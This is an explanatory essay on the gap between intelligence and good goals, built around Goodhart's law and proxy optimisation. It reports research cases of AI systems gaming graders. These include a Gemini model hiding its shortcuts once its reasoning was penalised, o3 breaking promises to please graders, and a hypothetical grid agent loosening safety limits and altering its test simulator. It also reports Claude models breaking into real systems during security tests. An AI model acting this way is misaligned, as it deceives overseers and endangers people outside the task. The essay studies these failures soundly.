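A weaker version of the argument is true. A system that becomes very good at predicting people will also become good at predicting what they find beautiful or wrong. Language models already do this to some extent. This ability gives them knowledge of human values, but how they use it depends on their goals.

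### Clever and wise

The phrase "evil genius" makes sense. If intelligence included good ends by definition, the phrase would be a contradiction, and learning that a mastermind had terrible aims would prove that he was stupid. People do sometimes call a clever person stupid for wasting their life, so the everyday meaning of intelligence is not perfectly clear. But we already have the word "wisdom" for the ability to judge what is worth doing. The Aeon essay on artificial souls gives a good reason to want machines that can question their own motives, but this is a reason to want wise machines and doesn't show that intelligence requires that ability.

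Keeping the concepts apart also makes "intelligence" more useful in Carnap's sense. To predict what a system could achieve, we need to know how skilled it is, whatever its aims. Bostrom defends his definition on these grounds, because a system can fail every moral test and still have a huge effect on the world. If we called only well-meaning systems intelligent, we would need another word for the ability that makes ill-intentioned ones dangerous.

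A system that works for people has to question its instructions, because people seldom say exactly what they want. A formal optimiser can do this if its objective is to satisfy a person whose wishes it has to work out, an approach proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a household robot calculates a 60% chance that its owner wants a pile of old papers thrown away, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case throwing them away would lose 20 points. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Asking first takes off 1 point for the interruption but lets the robot leave the papers alone if the owner needs them. The robot therefore asks, because the expected value of doing so is 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5.

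Kant would not have called a system autonomous if it aimed to satisfy its owner and never questioned whether that aim was worthy. But such a system can treat its instructions as evidence of what its owner wants, and so ask before throwing out a pile of paper, whereas a system whose only goal is to clear away paper would throw out the pile without asking.

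## What are the risks of a system that only optimises?

A robot that throws out useful papers because its only goal is to clear paper away has a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what its owner wants. The owner wants a tidy home without losing certain letters, but the amount of paper is much easier to measure. Proxies often work well until a system becomes very good at optimising them.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. Goodhart's law, as people usually put it now, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers spend the whole year drilling past papers.

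### How a better score can mean a worse result

Suppose a system has 10 units of a resource to divide between two goods, a and b. The true value of a division is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either good adds less value than the one before. The designer can measure only a, so the system's objective is √a.

| Units for a | Units for b | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
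| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As a increases from 2 units to 5, the proxy and the true value both rise, so a designer who tested the system only in that range would conclude that the proxy was reliable. As a increases from 5 to 10 and b falls from 5 to 0, the proxy rises from 2.24 to 3.16 while the true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. The last unit is the worst trade, since it adds 0.16 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 0.84. The system still makes that trade because its objective doesn't include b.

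Harder optimisation can also uncover loopholes. Suppose one plan in a million would be disastrous in reality but gets a huge score because of a flaw in the proxy. A system that considers 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 10 million is almost certain to find one and will choose it. Tests on the weaker system would therefore give little warning about the stronger one, even though both have the same objective.

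### When an incomplete objective leads to disaster

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy goes badly wrong. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot optimises a fixed proxy that covers only some of these features, and limited resources force the features to compete. If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level.

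Their main theorem is stronger. However low a level of value the person names, the robot will eventually push the world below it, provided two conditions hold:

- Extreme trades are bad. Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse for the person. Diminishing returns, as in the square roots above, tend to produce this.
- At least one feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

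The example with a and b doesn't meet the second condition, because b stops at zero and so the true value never drops below 3.16. Pollution and debt can keep getting worse for much longer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the two that are easiest to measure. In their simulation the site improves at first, then declines as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose.

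They also suggest two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list those features, and it can leave the robot with little to do. In the example, a system that started at 5 and 5 and had to preserve b could not improve anything, because all 10 units were already in use.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. If the designer of the two-feature system starts with a at 2 and b at 8, rewards a, and stops when both reach 5, the proxy only improves the outcome. The theorem behind this remedy guarantees improvement in small steps if the designer always rewards the features that currently matter most and the robot never wastes resources. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and the only sure protection would be to switch it off at once.

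### Catastrophe through competence

A newer paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), ties the danger more directly to ability. It studies objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system reached them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Training a system to imitate people's actions avoids some of the danger, but makes the system less likely to discover methods people don't know.

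An untrained humanoid robot that moves its joints at random falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises some arbitrary function of its camera images would be dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of cuts, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

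An engineer who spotted this could forbid it, but there would be countless other loopholes. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a safe objective would need:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p.

D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is divided by p because the agent needs back-up plans in case it can't reach a particular safe outcome. If D is 500 bits and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 500 million bits. For the coding agent, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of back-up plans.

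The theorem depends on the demanding assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who learns that people object to being poisoned can infer that they would object to being drowned. The paper also argues that it barely helps to know of groups of outcomes that each have a single value, but it still treats the groups as unrelated to one another. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can generalise much more widely. The result is therefore a better warning about objectives that have to list what matters case by case than about every objective people could build.

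The paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by a limited amount is better than doing nothing useful. Developers already apply limits of this kind when they stop training early or keep a model close to its earlier version. But a limit strict enough to prevent disasters may also rule out the cure for cancer.

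### What happened in training

Training by reward is a form of optimisation, and it produced a clear example of Goodhart's law when Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Silence about shortcuts had become a proxy for honest work, so anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

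A model might also learn to aim for reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary tests can't detect this as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model aiming for reward then behaves the same as one aiming for what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers trained these beliefs into the models because a capable model might disbelieve claims placed in a prompt or recognise a test.

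Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated the experiment with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when graders rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
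| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents, so the 87% rate was close to its normal behaviour. Later versions also tended to follow graders more closely in neutral choices of coding style, though the trend varied between tasks.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. They also tested an open model that someone had trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the documents said about graders shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

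*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not replicate. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 findings, but it suggests that training by reward need not produce a model that aims to satisfy its grader.

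### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a bad proxy is more varied training, which includes enough cases where the proxy and the real aim conflict for the model to learn the difference. This may fail when the proxy is reward itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

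As a rough calculation, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over several environments. In each environment, a local habit earns reward, such as always checking the units in physics problems. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in all of them. Each success makes a strategy 1% stronger. Reward-seeking starts out one ten-thousandth as strong as a local habit.

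| Number of environments | Strength of each local habit | Strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With 10 environments, each habit gets 100 rounds of practice and stays ahead of reward-seeking, but with 100 environments, each gets only 10 rounds and reward-seeking overtakes it. The calculation assumes that a rare strategy gets practice in every round and that reward-seeking always works, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict its strength in a real model.

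If the prediction is right, it is awkward for the formal view of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score measures success in a wide range of environments, and training a system for that success may push it towards seeking reward, which is AIXI's objective by design.

### Reckless pursuit of a task

Sometimes a system pursues its task and ignores nearly everything else. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

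The models had a false instruction, so the set-up is partly to blame. But people would expect a careful human tester to stop and ask after seeing signs that the system belonged to a real company.

### Does the danger depend on the word "intelligent"?

These results don't depend on whether the systems count as intelligent, and neither does the harm a blackout would do in the example of the grid's coding agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, and their theorem holds whatever method it uses to raise the proxy. Marklund and colleagues assume only that the system knows its environment well and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

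Müller and Cannon accept much of this. They think the damage from a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could perhaps be catastrophic, and that the problem of controlling AI would then take "a very different shape". That seems right in one respect, because a system that can't question its goals can't be relied on to notice that they are bad, so people have to do all the checking.

The harm a system can do depends on both its skill and what it can affect. A chess engine is very good at optimising, but its moves change only the board, while a much less impressive recommendation system can affect what millions of people read. Breadth of skill also matters, because a system skilled with computers, money and people has more ways to raise its score than one skilled only at chess.

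The traits that intelligence requires in practice make a system more dangerous if its objective is bad. A system that draws good analogies can apply a loophole from one task to another, and one that can judge which ideas are worth pursuing will find loopholes sooner.

### Would human-like traits make it safer?

People often satisfice, which means they stop at the first option that is good enough, and this shortcut offers some protection. In the example with a and b, a system that starts at 2 and 8 and stops when the proxy reaches 2.24 gets the best possible true value. But a target of 3.1 would take it well past the best point, to a true value of about 3.7. In a more complex problem, the first plan to meet the target might be harmful. Like early stopping, satisficing limits how hard a system optimises but gives it no information about which plans are bad.

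Johnson, Karimi and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024). They describe human wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Some are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others are metacognitive strategies for managing one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to context. They argue that AI is especially weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

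Anthropic's incidents support part of this argument, since a system that was better at doubting its assumptions might have realised that it was not in a simulation. But doubt changes a system's choice only if being wrong would affect its score on the objective. Suppose a system thinks there is a 5% chance that it is acting in the real world. An attack would earn 1 point in a simulation but do 1,000 points of damage in reality. If the objective includes the damage, the expected value of attacking is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49, and the system stops. If only success at the task counts, the attack is worth 1 point either way, and the system goes ahead however well it understands its own uncertainty.

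The o3 experiment shows the same limit. The late version of the model sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted, then did what the grader rewarded. Recognising the conflict is a metacognitive achievement of a kind, but it did not change the model's behaviour.

Training for such traits may still help. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and openness about their own thinking improved their results on several safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). The training improved GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour in subjects it hadn't covered, and made the model harder to corrupt with prompts to play a harmful character. Results on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly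 to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. Safety tests are also an imperfect measure because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that aims to satisfy its grader could score well on them too.

People are the best evidence that human-like traits are not enough to prevent these risks. In 2016, US regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission, possibly as many as two million. The employees had emotions, intuitions and a human sense of what mattered, and could reflect on what they were doing. But once the bank made the number of accounts a target, that number stopped being a good measure of what customers wanted. People who loved music and their children have also planned wars and run slave plantations.

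Human feelings such as guilt and sympathy may reduce harm. They are often the reason some people refuse to take part in a fraud. They help because they give a person something to care about besides the target. A designer who wanted the same protection in a machine would have to put other people's interests into its objective, but could do so without giving it feelings.

### Optimisers that meet other optimisers

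Even a good objective may not be enough when people and other machines react to what a system does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls an approach to AI "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Under this approach, developers train a model on old data and score it on tests that don't react to what it does. Once in use, the model changes the behaviour of the people and machines around it, and patterns it learned to exploit disappear. The paper calls such optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

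The paper describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco when several AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the false demand. Hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty, although every system has met its objective. In experiments, pricing algorithms in simulated markets have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

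A formal optimiser doesn't have to be solipsistic in this sense, because its world model can include other people's reactions. The environments AIXI considers, for example, can respond to what it does. (They must all be computable, so none can contain another AIXI.) But predicting a reaction doesn't remove a conflict of interests. Suppose two booking services each earn 3 points if both are honest. If only one makes phantom bookings, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both do, each earns 2. Each service earns more by making phantom bookings, whatever the other does, so two services that predict each other perfectly still end up with 2 points each instead of 3.

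A fine of 2 points for phantom bookings would fix this, because honesty would then earn more points in every case. Trivedi and colleagues recommend treating institutions as part of AI design, along with tests in which the other participants adapt and measures that preserve people's ability to act for themselves. Their argument is persuasive about settings like this one, but it doesn't show that mere optimisers are unusually bad at cooperation. People overfish for the same reason, and they invented fines and quotas because sympathy and good judgement had not been enough to prevent it.

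### Options that people couldn't imagine

In most stories about bad objectives, including the one about paperclips, a careful designer could have foreseen the ending. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer discusses options that the designer has no concepts for. Since nobody can give an example of an option humans can't imagine, he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The ants represent us, and the humans a superintelligence.

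| What the ants ask for | What happens |
|---|---|
| Humans do useful tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and an epidemic destroys many colonies |
| Humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters | Humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies |
| Humans may only give information | Humans understand a deadly fungus but can't explain it to the ants |
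| Humans may take only actions that ants can recognise | Humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Humans protect anthills and never alter them | Humans spread through the galaxy to defend one species on one planet |
| Humans do what ants would want if they understood everything | A council guesses, and puts some ants on spaceships that travel close to the speed of light |

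The anteater farm is another example of Goodhart's law, but one the ants could not have anticipated, because they couldn't understand what an anteater farm was even if someone tried to explain it. The stricter rules might prevent the farm, but they also prevent most of the good the humans could do. The final rule may not have a right answer, since an ant that could understand space travel would be very different from the ant whose wishes the council is trying to work out.

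Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. People would build the AI, whereas ants did not build humans, and a future AI might be only somewhat more capable than people, or more capable only in certain ways. People can also learn new concepts, which ants mostly can't. But Conitzer replies that nobody can be confident that people are able to understand everything important, and notes that after a century of work they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

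Genewein and colleagues give a different reason for caution about such stories: even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It might never manage to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. This would limit its options, but an option can be beyond someone's understanding without being almost magical, like an anteater farm, which needs only land, fences and anteaters.

The humans in the story are ordinary people with all the traits a formal optimiser might lack. The narrator of the farm memoir says they feel sad when an anteater eats some of the ants before the narrator can kill it. They keep the farm because it gives them more satisfaction on average.
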